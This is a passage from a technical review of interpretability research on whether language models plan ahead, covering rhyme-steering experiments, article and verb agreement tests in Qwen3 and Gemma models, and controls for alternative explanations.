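Some of these words will rhyme correctly by chance. Maar and colleagues estimate how often this happens from the other rhyme families, such as words ending in *-ight* or *-oat* in lines written to rhyme with "lake". The unsteered regeneration rate was above this chance level in all 23 models.

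On its own, the unsteered rate could just reflect the topic. A first line about a bird's wing makes a second line about birds likely, and "sing" is a natural word in such a line whether or not it has to rhyme. Steering is a better test because the first line is still about a bird's wing, but the model has to reach a different rhyme. The steered regeneration rates were close to the unsteered ones. In Gemma3-27B, they were also close for individual rhyme families, so there were no large differences between easy and difficult rhymes behind the average. The regeneration rate cannot rule out that the steering vector might carry some topic along with the sound.

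Another experiment with Gemma3-27B supports the link between the rhyme and the earlier words. Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the last word of the first line, to the line break, or to both. With both blocked, the model did badly, although it could still use the rest of the first line. With only one blocked, it still planned well, but the regeneration rate was highest with neither blocked. The topic of the other words in the first line is therefore not enough to explain the result, although the last word often contributes to the topic too.

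Steered and unsteered rates can match closely even when both are low. The words in ordinary lines may only weakly predict their rhymes, and the words in steered lines may predict the new rhymes just as weakly. Comparing the rates with chance is therefore at least as important as comparing them with each other.

Individual lines show how the path changes. For four couplets in Gemma2-9B, Maar and colleagues looked at a point in the second line where steering strongly changed the model's predictions, and compared the first token of the old continuation with the first token of the new one. They report differences in the model's scores, which the table converts to odds:

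| First line ends in | Start of second line | Old and new endings | Odds without steering | Odds with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "brick" | And stood for years, enduring | "every trick" / "sun and rain" | 13 to 1 for the old | 240 to 1 for the new |
| "pain" | Now he's laid upon the floor, | "in vain" / "quite sick" | 29 to 1 for the old | 118 to 1 for the new |
| "wing" | Soaring above | "where true joy will sing" / "bathed in golden light" | 2 million to 1 for the old | 30 to 1 for the new |
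| "height" | Echoing whispers of legends, though the | "day and the night" / "ages they sing" | 140 to 1 for the old | 2.5 to 1 for the new |

In the third couplet, "bathed" goes from almost impossible to the clear favourite over "where", several words before the rhyme. Many readers would complete "bathed in golden" with "light", and "sun and" with "rain". The other two examples are less convincing, because "quite" could come before almost any adjective and "the ages they" does little to suggest "sing". All four examples come from places where the researchers already knew that steering had a large effect, so they are not typical positions in a line.

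### Changes in probability along the line

The regeneration rate applies to a finished line. Four further measures, which Maar and colleagues describe in an appendix, compare the model's predictions with and without steering at each position in a second line that the model wrote without steering. Because the text is the same both times, an early difference in the predictions can't cause later ones by changing the words that follow.

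The first two measures are the share of positions where the most likely token differs and the share where the probability distributions are far apart, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL = Σₜ P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t))

P(t) is the probability of token t without steering, and Q(t) is its probability with steering. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. Maar and colleagues count a position if the divergence there is greater than 1. With natural logarithms, a divergence above 1 means that steering makes the tokens the model would normally write less likely by a factor of more than 2.7, on a geometric average.

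The other two measures record how early the effect begins, as the percentage of the line left at that point. One uses the point where the most likely token first differs, and the other uses the point where the divergence first exceeds 1. A high percentage means steering affects the line from near its start.

Larger models and instruction-tuned models generally scored higher, as they did on the regeneration rate. Size made much less difference to how early the effect began. The base Gemma 2 models had unusually high divergences but were not exceptional on the measures that do not use divergence, so results based on the fixed threshold of 1 may not be comparable between models.

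A model that changed only its last word would still score above zero on the first two measures, since the last word is one of the positions. In a line of eight tokens, it would score 12.5%. A vector that just made the model's word choices more erratic would also raise all four measures.

Steering can take effect early and still give a poor result. When Maar and colleagues looked only at cases where the model rhymed reliably, how soon steering took effect was only weakly related to the other measures. In some lines, the model wrote a suitable rhyme word before the line would naturally have ended.

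### Steering rhyme features in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They had Qwen3-32B write 985 new first lines on 43 topics, to avoid couplets that the models might have memorised. Each of the five models then wrote a second line, always choosing the most likely token.

The largest model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if a matching vowel was enough. For example, after "Two hearts entwined where vows take root", Qwen3-14B wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit", while the 8-billion-parameter model wrote "A love that time cannot undo". Even in the successful line, the words before "fruit" do little to suggest it. Without the first line, "A love that grows in tender" could end in many ways, and "fruit" is not the most obvious.

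To change the rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoder features. Because the Qwen3 models represent a rhyme's vowel and final consonant separately, the researchers looked for features that stand for either sound. They examined the ten tokens that activate a feature most strongly and accepted the feature if:

- all ten were shorter than five characters
- no word appeared more than five times
- at least seven began with the same vowel or ended with the same consonant

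Most of the features that this rule finds do concern rhyme, but it also misses a fair number.

The researchers multiplied the activations of the old rhyme's features by −3 at the end of the first line. They then took a random couplet with a different rhyme and added its rhyme features at seven times their original strength. If the new features were inactive beforehand, the total change is

Δ = −4 Σ aᵢdᵢ + 7 Σ bⱼdⱼ

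Here aᵢ is the normal activation of an old feature, bⱼ is the activation of a new feature in the other couplet, and each d is the direction its feature adds to the model's activations. The first factor is −4 because changing a to −3a adds −4a. The values −3 and 7 came from trial and error.

In the larger models, about 40% of the steered lines ended in the new rhyme, or up to 60% counting matching vowels. Hanna and Ameisen compare the 40% with the 60% of lines that rhyme without steering. But they steered only couplets that the model had rhymed successfully the first time, so the real shortfall is larger than that difference of about 20 percentage points.

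Steering also changed the earlier words in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, where steered lines diverged from the originals sooner than randomly sampled lines did. This was true even when the steered model always chose the most likely token, so the steering must have changed the words. However, the point where two lines diverge does not show whether the words in the new line lead to the new rhyme.

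### The licensing test

Hanna and Ameisen then removed the last word from both the original and the steered lines, kept the first line in place, and had the model complete each text. With steering on, the model produced the new rhyme about equally often after either text. With steering off, it produced the old rhyme nearly 100% of the time after the original text and nearly 60% of the time after the steered text. They conclude that the results show no strong backward planning, although the larger models' results "trend in the right direction".

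Two of these four results follow almost automatically from the method. If a model always chooses the most likely token, it will write the same last word again when given its own line without that word. It therefore has to produce the old rhyme after the original text with steering off, because the researchers had selected couplets that rhymed. It also has to produce the new rhyme after the steered text with steering on as often as it did when it first wrote the line, about 40% of the time in the larger models.

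Steering produced the new rhyme about as often after the old text as after the rewritten text, so the rewritten words did not help the model reach the new rhyme while steering was on.

The rewritten words might prepare for the new rhyme even if they don't raise the success rate. Suppose that, whatever the preceding text, steering is strong enough to force the new rhyme in 40 of 100 couplets and too weak to produce it in the other 60. The success rate will then be 40% with both the old and the new text. All 40 successful lines could contain good preparation, such as "bathed in a golden", and this comparison would not detect it.

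With steering off, the model returned to the old rhyme after nearly 60% of the steered texts. It therefore chose the new rhyme after at most about 40% of them, and possibly none. The drop from 100% to 60% doesn't show that the new words suit the old rhyme less well, because the 100% results from the method. A different line that the model had written without steering would probably also score below 100%. Hanna and Ameisen warn that their selection of couplets inflated the higher figure.

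The licensing test may also have used too few couplets. The tracing covered at most 100 successful couplets per model. If the test used the same ones, it could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points between the two texts.

Their tracing gives a reason to expect little preparation. In most of the couplets they examined in the larger models, information about the rhyme reached the second line only near its end. When they strengthened the features that mark the approaching end of a line, the rhyme came more than two tokens early in all but the smallest model. Maar and colleagues also found that in Gemma2-9B the rhyme influences predictions mostly towards the end of the line. A model that uses the rhyme so late can choose a word or two to prepare for it, such as "golden", but not the whole line.

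### Possible reasons for the disagreement

| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | 23 from four families, 1 to 32 billion parameters | 5 from Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion |
| **New rhyme** | One of ten chosen families | The rhyme of a random couplet |
| **Change to the activations** | Average difference × 1.5, in one layer | Selected features × −3 and × 7 |
| **Writing the lines** | 50 random samples per first line | The most likely token each time |
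| **First line, when the model fills in the last word** | Removed | Kept |
| **Steering, when the model fills in the last word** | Off | On for the new rhyme, off for the old |
| **Main comparison** | Steered and ordinary lines, each scored on its own rhyme | Steered and original lines, both scored on the new rhyme |

The last three rows probably explain most of the disagreement. Maar and colleagues test whether the words alone point to the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen test whether the words add anything when the model is already being pushed strongly towards that rhyme and its context also includes a first line that sets up the old one. The words can point to the new rhyme on their own and still add nothing under those conditions. Maar and colleagues' test is closer to what licensing means, since it concerns the intermediate tokens by themselves.

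Always choosing the most likely token can also hide improvements. Suppose the new text raises the chance of the correct rhyme, "light", from 5% to 25%, but "sun" has a 30% chance. The model writes "sun" every time, so the new text scores zero. With random sampling, the model would write "light" about five times as often as before.

The choice of models cannot be the whole explanation, because both studies tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and Maar and colleagues found regeneration above chance in these models too. The two Qwen models may still plan less than others. Qwen3-8B rhymed slightly less well than the instruction-tuned Gemma3-1B, which is one eighth of its size.

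Ma and Rui compared models using the same method in each. They replaced the activations at the last word of the first line, in all layers, with those from a line with a different rhyme. The table shows how often the model then produced the new rhyme.

| Family | Smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| **Qwen3** | 0.6B: 1%, 1.7B: 15%, 4B: 42%, 8B: 53%, 14B: 63%, 32B: 76% |
| **Gemma-3** | 1B: 37%, 4B: 78%, 12B: 90%, 27B: 85% |
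| **Llama-3** | 1B: 59%, 3B: 87%, 8B: 79%, 70B: 75% |

Qwen3 models with fewer than 32 billion parameters are harder to redirect than similarly sized models from the other families. A study of small and medium Qwen3 models will therefore find weaker effects even if its method is sound. The rates are rough because they come from only five pairs of prompts, and they measure changes in the final rhyme, not in the words before it.

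The same table suggests that the selected features miss part of the rhyme. Replacing everything at the last word gave the new rhyme 53% of the time in Qwen3-8B and 63% in Qwen3-14B, compared with about 40% for the features. The two studies used different couplets, but we would expect a gap if the rule for finding rhyme features overlooks many of them, because some of the old rhyme would still influence the line.

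Features are not always worse than whole activations. In one Gemma 2 9B couplet, Maar and colleagues steered with the difference between two sparse autoencoder features, one for words that rhyme with "night" and one for words that rhyme with "deep", and got the new rhyme in 832 of 1,000 lines. In Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin could redirect the rhyme only with features. The result seems to depend on which features the researcher finds and how strongly the researcher changes them.

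Strength may especially matter for the intermediate tokens. A factor of 1.5 keeps the activations fairly close to those a different first line would have produced. A factor of 7 produces activations that probably never occur in ordinary text. These may force a sound at the end of the line without triggering whatever the model normally does to prepare for it.

A line can change a great deal without its new words leading to the new rhyme. In a third method, Maar and colleagues trained a probe to recognise rhyme families and steered Gemma2-9B with the probe's weights. After a first line about a house of reddish brick, the model wrote "And stood steadfast, defying winter's core". The rhyme and most of the words are new, but "defying winter's" leads more naturally to "cold" or "might" than to "core". Maar and colleagues do not report regeneration rates for this method or the two-feature method,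 so it is unclear whether lines like this are rare.

The choice of rhymes may also have helped Maar and colleagues. Families such as *-ight*, *-ow* and *-ee* contain many common words, so a model has many ways to reach one from almost any topic. A rhyme taken from a random couplet may have only a few suitable words. If steering calls for a rhyme with "root" in a poem about winter, even a model that plans as well as it can might not find a line that leads naturally to one.

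### An experiment that would decide between them

The quickest test would need no new steering. Both teams have released their code, and Maar and colleagues have also released the lines their models wrote. A researcher could reproduce the steered lines from Hanna and Ameisen, remove the first line and the last word of each couplet, and calculate the regeneration rate for the new rhyme. If that rate were clearly higher for the steered lines than for the original lines, the two studies would disagree mainly because they measured different things. For the reverse test, a researcher could put the steered lines from Maar and colleagues back under their first lines, turn the steering on, and check whether they still do better than the original lines.

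A full comparison would use both methods of steering on the same first lines and the same new rhymes, in models such as Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-27B. The researcher would adjust the strength of each method until both gave the new rhyme equally often, so that neither had an advantage at the last word. Every old and new text would then need a last word under three conditions:

- without the first line
- with the first line and no steering
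- with the first line and steering

The researcher would record the total probability of all words with the old rhyme and of all words with the new one, instead of recording a single chosen word. This would reveal small improvements and show how likely the new rhyme is after the new text when steering is off, which is the figure missing from the licensing test.

| Where the new text makes the new rhyme more likely without steering | Most likely reason for the disagreement |
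|---|---|
| **With both methods, in both models** | The licensing test could not detect the effect |
| **Only with the average difference** | The selected features missed part of the rhyme or were too strong |
| **Only in Gemma** | The Qwen3 models prepare less for their rhymes |
| **Nowhere** | The regeneration rates depended on the original first lines or the choice of rhymes |

Each text should also have a score for a third rhyme that nobody steered towards. Steering might make lines vaguer, so that they fit more endings and every rhyme's score rises a little. If the rewritten words prepare for the new rhyme, its score should rise more than the third rhyme's.

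If the new text raised the chance of the new rhyme from 10% to 15%, and the researcher recorded one word per line, the experiment would need about 700 independent lines of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The 985 existing first lines would be enough unless the researcher discarded most of them for failing to rhyme. The two teams may run the experiment together, since Maar mentioned on Manifund that his co-author Denis Paperno might continue to study implicit planning with Michael Hanna.

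## Articles, verbs and short phrases chosen for a later word

Deciding whether "bathed in a golden" leads up to "light" takes some judgement. Grammatical agreement gives a cleaner test, because a rule determines which earlier word suits the later one. A model should write "an" before "accountant" but "a" before "bookkeeper". The test is small, since it checks only one word with two possible forms.

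Psychologists have also used the choice between "a" and "an" to study whether readers predict the sound of coming words. Nieuwland, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension*, recorded the brain activity of 334 people as they read sentences such as one about a boy flying a kite on a breezy day. An unexpected noun produced a clear response, but an unexpected "an" before it did not. A well-known 2005 study had reported a response to both. Nieuwland and colleagues point out that "an" does not rule out a kite, because the boy could be flying "an old kite". Similarly, a language model that writes "a" because it is going to write "certified accountant" has made no mistake, but a test that counts only "an" as correct will mark it wrong.

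### Four agreement tasks

Hanna and Ameisen built three sets of examples in which a later word determines the form of an earlier one, and added a few sentences in Chinese:

| Task | Example | Next word | Later word | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a / an** | Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant | 458 (353 need "a", 105 need "an") |
| **is / are** | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 | 360 |
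| **el / la** (Spanish "the") | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el | pulpo (octopus) | 411 (223 need "el", 188 need "la") |
| **Chinese measure words** | In the pond there swam four | the measure word for fish | fish | 10 |

A measure word stands between a number and a noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle". Chinese requires one after every number, and different nouns take different ones.

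The researchers measured recall, which for "an" is the share of examples needing "an" in which "an" was the model's most likely next token. The Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Recall of "an" then rose with model size and passed 80% at 14 billion parameters. The two smallest models also failed to write "is", the 4-billion model did slightly worse than chance, and models from 8 billion upwards were always right. In Spanish, recall of "la" never rose above 60%, and the models had few features for the coming noun. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen3 may not be very good at Spanish.

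Older models also favoured the more common "a". Miller and Neo (2023), in *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, ran GPT-2 Large on about 10 million tokens of text. The word "an" occurred 12,000 times, but it was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times. Even a model with perfectly accurate probabilities would rank "an" first less often than it occurs, because "a" ranks first whenever it is slightly more likely. For the same reason, a recall of zero does not show that the coming noun has no effect on the article, since the noun may raise the probability of "an" without making it the top prediction.

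### From "accountant" to "an"

To find out how Qwen3-14B arrives at "an", Hanna and Ameisen traced the features behind its prediction. At the word "is", they found this chain:

1. The description of the job activates features for accounting and accountants.
2. These activate features that promote the word itself, such as one for words beginning with "acc".
3. These in turn activate features that promote "a" or "an", which the researchers label *say "a/an"*.

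Components like those in the last step were already known. Miller and Neo compared a GPT-2 prompt about picking fruit from an apple tree with one about a lemon tree, and found that a single neuron accounted for half of the difference in the model's preference for "an". *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) then showed that attention heads can activate such neurons in particular contexts. One head activated the neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as", but not in "such as". These studies explain how a model promotes its next word. The Qwen3 chain is new because it starts from a word the model has not yet reached.

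The researchers tested the chain by changing the planning features. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at "is" and either promoted the later word or had that word in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. They set these features to zero where a model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one.

| Change | Effect on the probability of the correct article |
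|---|---|
| **Planning features set to zero** | Falls for "an", hardly changes for "a" |
| **Planning features multiplied by five** | Rises sharply for "an", hardly changes for "a" |
| **Random features set to zero** | Occasionally falls |
| **Random features multiplied by five** | Does not improve |

The researchers changed as many random features as planning features, choosing random ones that were active at the same position. Changing the random features didn't help, so it is unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have produced "an". Multiplying the planning features also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often get "an" wrong on their own.

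The difference between "an" and "a" makes sense if the model favours "a" by default. Suppose the log-odds of "an" over "a" are the sum of a default and a contribution from the noun:

log-odds of "an" = default + noun

As an invented example, if the default log-odds of "an" over "a" are −2 and "accountant" adds 3, the model writes "an" with a probability of 73%. Without the noun's contribution, that falls to 12%. If "baker" instead subtracts 1, the model writes "a" with a probability of 95%, which falls only to 88% without the noun's contribution. The model could therefore be choosing "a" to suit "baker" even though the effect is small and hard for the experiment to detect.

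The effect on "an" might have a simpler explanation. The direction that stands for "accountant" might partly overlap with the one that promotes "an", so adding more "accountant" would also raise "an" without any step in between. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features again but froze all the model's other features at their normal values. The planning features could then affect the output directly, but not by activating later features such as *say "a/an"*.

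The effects were much weaker. Setting the planning features to zero did less harm, and multiplying them by five lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. Most of the influence must therefore pass through later features. The model may have learned this link separately for each noun, without a general rule about vowels, but it would still count as a plan.

In another experiment, the researchers added the planning features while the models were continuing simple children's stories. The models often wrote the planned word but rarely put "a" or "an" before it. The "accountant" features can determine whether the model writes "a" or "an" when the sentence already calls for an article, but they rarely make it write an article where it otherwise would not.

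### Whether "an accountant" is a single unit

A model might store "an accountant" as one unit, as it might store "New York". Writing "an" would then be the start of a long word, and no more a plan than writing "New". Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also fit the verb to the number after it in "there is 1 dog left", where a stored unit is much less plausible. The model has to work out the number by subtraction, and features for "1" activate features that promote "is". Setting the number features to zero made "is" less likely, and multiplying them made it more likely.

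This is a good argument against the idea that the whole phrase is one unit, though a model could still have learned "is 1" as a common pair. The evidence comes mostly from the number 1, because features for it were more common than features for larger numbers. The researchers could not tell whether the models lack features for larger numbers or the transcoders missed them.

The Chinese sentences are useful because the researchers replaced the target instead of only weakening or strengthening it. They suppressed the features for the noun in one sentence, such as "fish", and added those for the noun in another, such as "bird". This produced the second noun's measure word in 52% of the pairings in the most successful model and about 20% in the least successful, and the rate generally rose with model size. Freezing the later features roughly halved the effect. Some measure words are close in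 meaning to their nouns, so part of the effect may be direct association. The set of sentences is also very small, and the researchers chose ones for which at least the larger models already gave the expected word.

The researchers also gave the models the wrong article and let them continue. The best models still wrote the intended noun 30% to 40% of the time, which suggests that the choice of noun can persist after an article that does not fit it. After the wrong verb, the smaller models nearly always kept the right number. In Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the number helps determine the verb, but these models were also much more likely to change the number to agree with a wrong verb. After "is", they tended to write "1" even when the subtraction gave another answer.

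### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues tested the same kind of agreement in 23 models, using questions with short answers. They chose ten pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale" or "eye" and "heart", and steered each pair in both directions. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote questions that strongly suggested each noun, and the researchers kept those that at least two of three small models could answer. They used 13 questions per noun to compute the steering vectors and five to test them. Each pair also had seven neutral questions that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

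They computed the vectors as they had for rhymes. They tried adding the vectors at the last word of the question, the question mark and the line break after it, and kept whichever layer and position worked best. The best position was usually the last word. The question mark worked best for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B on the suggestive questions, and for the Llama and Qwen models on the neutral ones.

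Steering made the new noun more common in the answers, though on the suggestive questions it was still much rarer than when a question asked for it. The articles also changed as expected in all 23 models. For example, steering from "elephant" towards "whale" made "an" less common and "a" more common. On neutral questions, the effect was stronger in instruction-tuned models.

Maar and colleagues take the change of article as evidence of backward planning, but the noun may not have caused that change. Every question about elephants calls for "an" and every question about whales calls for "a", so the difference between their average activations could contain information about the article as well as the animal. Adding that difference as a vector might then change the article and the noun separately. The researchers also counted articles and nouns separately, so their figures do not show how often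 the new article came with the new noun.

A smaller test on Gemma3-27B shows that this is a real concern. The model answered questions like "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", with its answer starting "Now there". The correct number was always 1 or 3. Without steering, the model nearly always got both the verb and the number right. The researchers then steered at the question mark towards the other answer:

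| | From 1 to 3 | From 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrote the new verb** | 52.8% | 9.4% |
| **Wrote the new number** | 0.0% | 9.0% |

When the researchers steered from 1 to 3, the model wrote "are" about half the time but never wrote "3". The vector could therefore change the verb without changing the number, so a changed verb alone doesn't show that the model was preparing for a new number.

When steered from 3 to 1 on the question about the keys, the model wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. There were only ten test questions for each answer, so this one question could account for almost all of the 9.4% average for the verb.

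Maar and colleagues also checked whether the new verb had caused the new number. They removed the steering and put "is" into the prompt, and the model never wrote "1". The vector must therefore have affected the number other than through the verb, so it probably carried information about the answer. However, this does not show that this information produced "is". To show that, a researcher would have to change the represented number without changing the representation of the verb. The feature experiments in Qwen3 come closer to this because they select features by the later word.

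### Preparing short phrases in stories

Hanna and Ameisen also looked for preparation that takes several words and allows a freer choice than agreement, which involves one word with a few possible forms. In a small minority of couplets, they had found features that promoted a particular rhyme word before the model reached it, such as a *say "night"* feature that was active before the model finished the phrase "in the night". They thought such features might prepare short phrases, even though the couplets as a whole showed little backward planning.

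To test this, they added the features while the models continued 100 fragments of simple children's stories, where the models probably had no strong plan. For each model, they used the ten words with the most such features and set the features to three, five or seven times their original values. In a story about a girl going for a walk, the model normally continued "She saw a cat and started to follow it". With the *say "night"* features added, it wrote "She saw a cat in the night". Adding the features for "dream" often led to "recurring dream" or "American dream".

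The researchers then checked three things:

1. A program checked whether the output contained the word.
2. Claude judged whether the text was coherent up to that word. It agreed with the researchers on 80% of a sample, and most of its errors were incoherent texts that it had accepted.
3. Where the text passed both checks and had changed before the word, the researchers judged by hand whether the new words prepared for it. They examined 100 outputs per model.

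Larger models wrote the word more often and prepared for it more often, but their texts were no more coherent. Even in Qwen3-14B, only about 10% of outputs passed all three checks. The result also depended on steering strength. When the steering was too strong, the model put the word where it did not fit or wrote only that word.

Some of the successful phrases show more preparation for the later word than others. After "a recurring", "dream" is one of the most natural words, but after "She saw a cat in the", "garden" or "house" would fit as well as "night". The researchers also checked the phrases by hand, knowing which word they were looking for, so they may have judged generously. A regeneration rate would have measured how strongly the new text led to the word.

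Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the features may work by promoting common phrases that end in the target word. A feature for "night" would then make the whole phrase "in the night" more likely. This is more than inserting a word, because the model writes two suitable words first, but less than working out how to bring night into the story. This mechanism could fail for any target word that doesn't end a familiar phrase.

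### Growth with model size

The agreement tasks suggest why larger models do better. On examples that need "an", the two smallest Qwen3 models had very few active planning features. The medium-sized models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, had many when they got the article right and noticeably fewer when they got it wrong. Qwen3-14B had many in both cases. The medium-sized models therefore seem to have much of the mechanism but do not always activate it strongly enough. Multiplying their planning features by five helped, which fits this explanation.

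A model could also choose the wrong article because it does not know the noun, which may explain some of the small models' errors on the "a/an" task. Missing knowledge cannot explain their errors with "is", because they could do the subtraction.

Instruction tuning matters as well as size. Hanna and Ameisen compared the models with their base versions and found that, from 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the base versions were better at choosing "an", while only the instruction-tuned versions learned to choose "is" reliably. They suggest that the "an" sentences are more like ordinary training text and that instruction tuning includes more arithmetic. These mixed results make it hard to support the suggestion by Maar and colleagues, based on their own tests, that instruction tuning improves planning in general.

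The different skills may also develop separately. Qwen3-14B chooses "an" well but prepares little for its rhymes. In Gemma2-9B, Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhyme information contribute little to answering questions, where a different head seems to matter more. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan for one task at a time, starting with common tasks that most reduce the training loss. They also find that forward planning improves earlier than backward planning. A model has to learn only once that a job description points to "accountant", but it must learn separately how to prepare for that word in each kind of sentence.

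Rhyme information at the line break also increases with model size. Ma and Rui measured how much more accurately a probe predicted the coming rhyme from the line break than from the next token. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was clearly above zero only in the largest model tested. Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break, where patching a single layer changed the rhyme in up to 63% of completions. Llama-3.1-70B did not use it despite being more than twice as large, so size alone does not determine whether a model relies on an early representation.

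### Whether one prepared word is enough

Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, choosing "an" to fit "accountant" is planning. Requiring the preparation to be longer would mean setting an arbitrary minimum number of words. It would also put "an" in the same category as the "is" in "The capital of Texas is Austin", even though "is" would be the same for any city and "an" depends on the noun that follows.

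But choosing a single article lacks much of what makes planning difficult. The model has two forms to choose from, grammar determines which is right, and the result comes in the next word. It does not have to compare several routes to "accountant" or give up a likely word now because it would cause trouble five words later. It also does not have to put several actions in order, which Hanna and Ameisen include in their description of planning.

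It therefore seems reasonable to call these cases plans if researchers report how far ahead the preparation starts and how many real alternatives the model had. With "an", the model prepares one word ahead and chooses between two forms. With "a recurring dream", it still prepares only a word or two ahead, but it could have written almost anything. The second case is better evidence of an ability that might matter for hidden aims, but researchers have found it much harder to produce.

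## Other causes of rewriting and the controls that separate them

A rewritten line can lead naturally to its new ending without the model having stored a target word and written towards it. The intervention may have changed one early word, and the rest of the line followed from that. It may have made a whole topic more likely, or damaged the model. It may have changed how the model processes the first line, so that the second line is an ordinary response to what is in effect a different prompt. Researchers have run some of the controls that would distinguish these explanations. The last explanation is the hardest to exclude, especially for open models.

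### One changed word and what follows from it

Every word a model writes becomes part of its input. If an injection turns "His" into "The" at the start of the second line of the carrot couplet, the rest of the line will probably change even if the injection has no further effect. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) found that steering only at the start of an answer, often at a single token, keeps much of the effect of steering throughout. It could also influence the format of a final answer that came after reasoning. The paper leaves open whether this happens because the model's internal state stays altered or because the later text depends on the first words.

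An accidental change of word can explain why a line is different, but not why it ends in the injected word. The more serious possibility is that the injection makes one early word more likely, and that word then makes the ending likely. After "Soaring above bathed in", for example, a model could produce "golden light" with little further influence from the injection.

To test whether a changed opening explains the new target word, researchers can force the model's early words. If an unsteered model given the new opening reaches the new target as often as the steered model did, the opening is enough to produce it. If a steered model given the old opening still reaches the new target, a changed opening isn't necessary.

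Several experiments come close to these tests. Ma and Rui's patching prompts already contain the first three words of the second line, such as "when suddenly they", and these words are the same for both rhymes. Patching still changed the rhyme, so the new ending did not depend on a new opening. When Maar and colleagues put "is" into the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1", so changing the verb was not enough to change the number. Hanna and Ameisen gave their models the whole steered line except its last word, and the models still returned to the old rhyme nearly 60% of the time. They also found that steering changes the larger models' lines earlier than random sampling does.

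A single changed word can still be part of a plan. If steering made "bathed" more likely because it leads to "light", the model prepared for the rhyme in one step, much as it does when it writes "an" before "accountant". To check this, a researcher could force the model to use other openings that, without steering, are about as likely as "bathed". If "bathed" was preparation, it should raise the chance of the new rhyme more than most of those openings do.

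### Words on the same topic

A vector for "rabbit" may make related words more likely, as in the line about pages that "hop and bounce", and those words then make "rabbit" more likely. The same can happen with rhymes. Lines that rhyme with "boat" are often about water, so their average activation may represent water as well as the sound.

One control is to inject a related word that is not the target. If a vector for "meadow" produced as many lines about hopping rabbits as a vector for "rabbit", the topic alone would be enough to explain the rewriting. Nobody seems to have run this control in the models that rewrite whole lines. The nearest evidence comes from Gemma 2 2B, where Jacopin chose features by how closely they matched the embedding of the wanted rhyme word. Many of these features represented related ideas instead of the word itself, and injecting them never produced the word. Holding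 a feature for nature and the outdoors active across four layers gave text about nature, but not the rhyme. This shows that the right topic does not necessarily lead to a particular word. However, Jacopin injected the features just before the last word, so the topic could not affect the earlier words in the line.

The other control is to use two rhymes with the same topic. Ma and Rui did this, in effect, through their choice of prompts. Each of their five pairs consists of two first lines that differ only in the last word, and the two words mean nearly the same:

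| Original ending | Replacement | Example of a patched second line |
|---|---|---|
| **doom** | dread | when suddenly they heard a creaking bed |
| **bliss** | joy | until they all became a toy |
| **dark** | night | and then she saw a strange and eerie light |
| **grief** | pain | as though the sky had lost its rain |
| **fright** | fear | and hoped that someone would appear |

"Dark" and "night" suggest much the same scene, so a change of topic can hardly explain why the patched line ends in "light". But Ma and Rui scored only the last word, so their scores don't show whether the earlier words lead up to it. In "until they all became a toy", the last word rhymes with "joy", but the earlier words don't lead up to "toy". Five pairs are too few to estimate how often the earlier words do lead up to the rhyme.

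These pairs could easily provide the missing test. A researcher could write a few hundred of them, patch one ending into the other within each pair, remove the last word of each new second line and calculate the regeneration rate. A high rate for the new rhyme would be hard to attribute to the topic. Maar and colleagues balanced the words in some of their rhyme families but did not match the families' topics.

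The topic explanation is weakest for grammatical agreement, because the choice between "a" and "an" depends only on the sound that follows. Features for "accountant" raise the probability of "an", and the frozen-feature control showed that they do so mostly through later features, so a shared topic is not a plausible cause.

### A damaged model

A large enough disturbance will change almost any line. The usual controls are to add a random vector of the same size, replace the activation with zeros, or copy in an activation from an unrelated sentence. If the effect is specific, none of these should produce the new rhyme.

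Ma and Rui ran the last two controls at the end of the first line, in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. The unrelated sentence was about warm weather and singing birds. Both controls almost never produced the new rhyme, at any layer. Real patching produced it up to 90% of the time in Qwen and 96% in Gemma on the pair "fright" and "fear".

Jacopin tested random features and random directions in small models. None of them raised the new rhyme word above a probability of 0.00007. Each random feature also promotes some word of its own, which gives a stricter comparison:

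| Model | Rhyme feature | Best random feature, for its own word |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 2 2B** | 0.48 | 0.0000036 |
| **Llama 3.2 1B** | 0.85 | 0.0029 |
| **Qwen3-0.6B** | 0.009 | 0.0023 |

The rhyme feature is far stronger in the first two models but only about four times as strong in Qwen, where Jacopin does not count the result as specific to the feature. Jacopin also repeated the Gemma experiment with random weights and with shuffled trained weights. In these controls, the injection multiplied the new word's probability by at most 99, compared with almost ten million in the trained model. The effect therefore depends on what the model has learned, not just on the method.

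Another of Jacopin's experiments shows why removing a target is weaker evidence than replacing it. In Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin copied in the activation from a poem with a different rhyme. This cut the odds of the model's preferred word by a factor of about 17,000 relative to any word whose score stayed the same, but the model never produced the intended rhyme. A researcher who checked only whether the old word disappeared would have counted this as a success.

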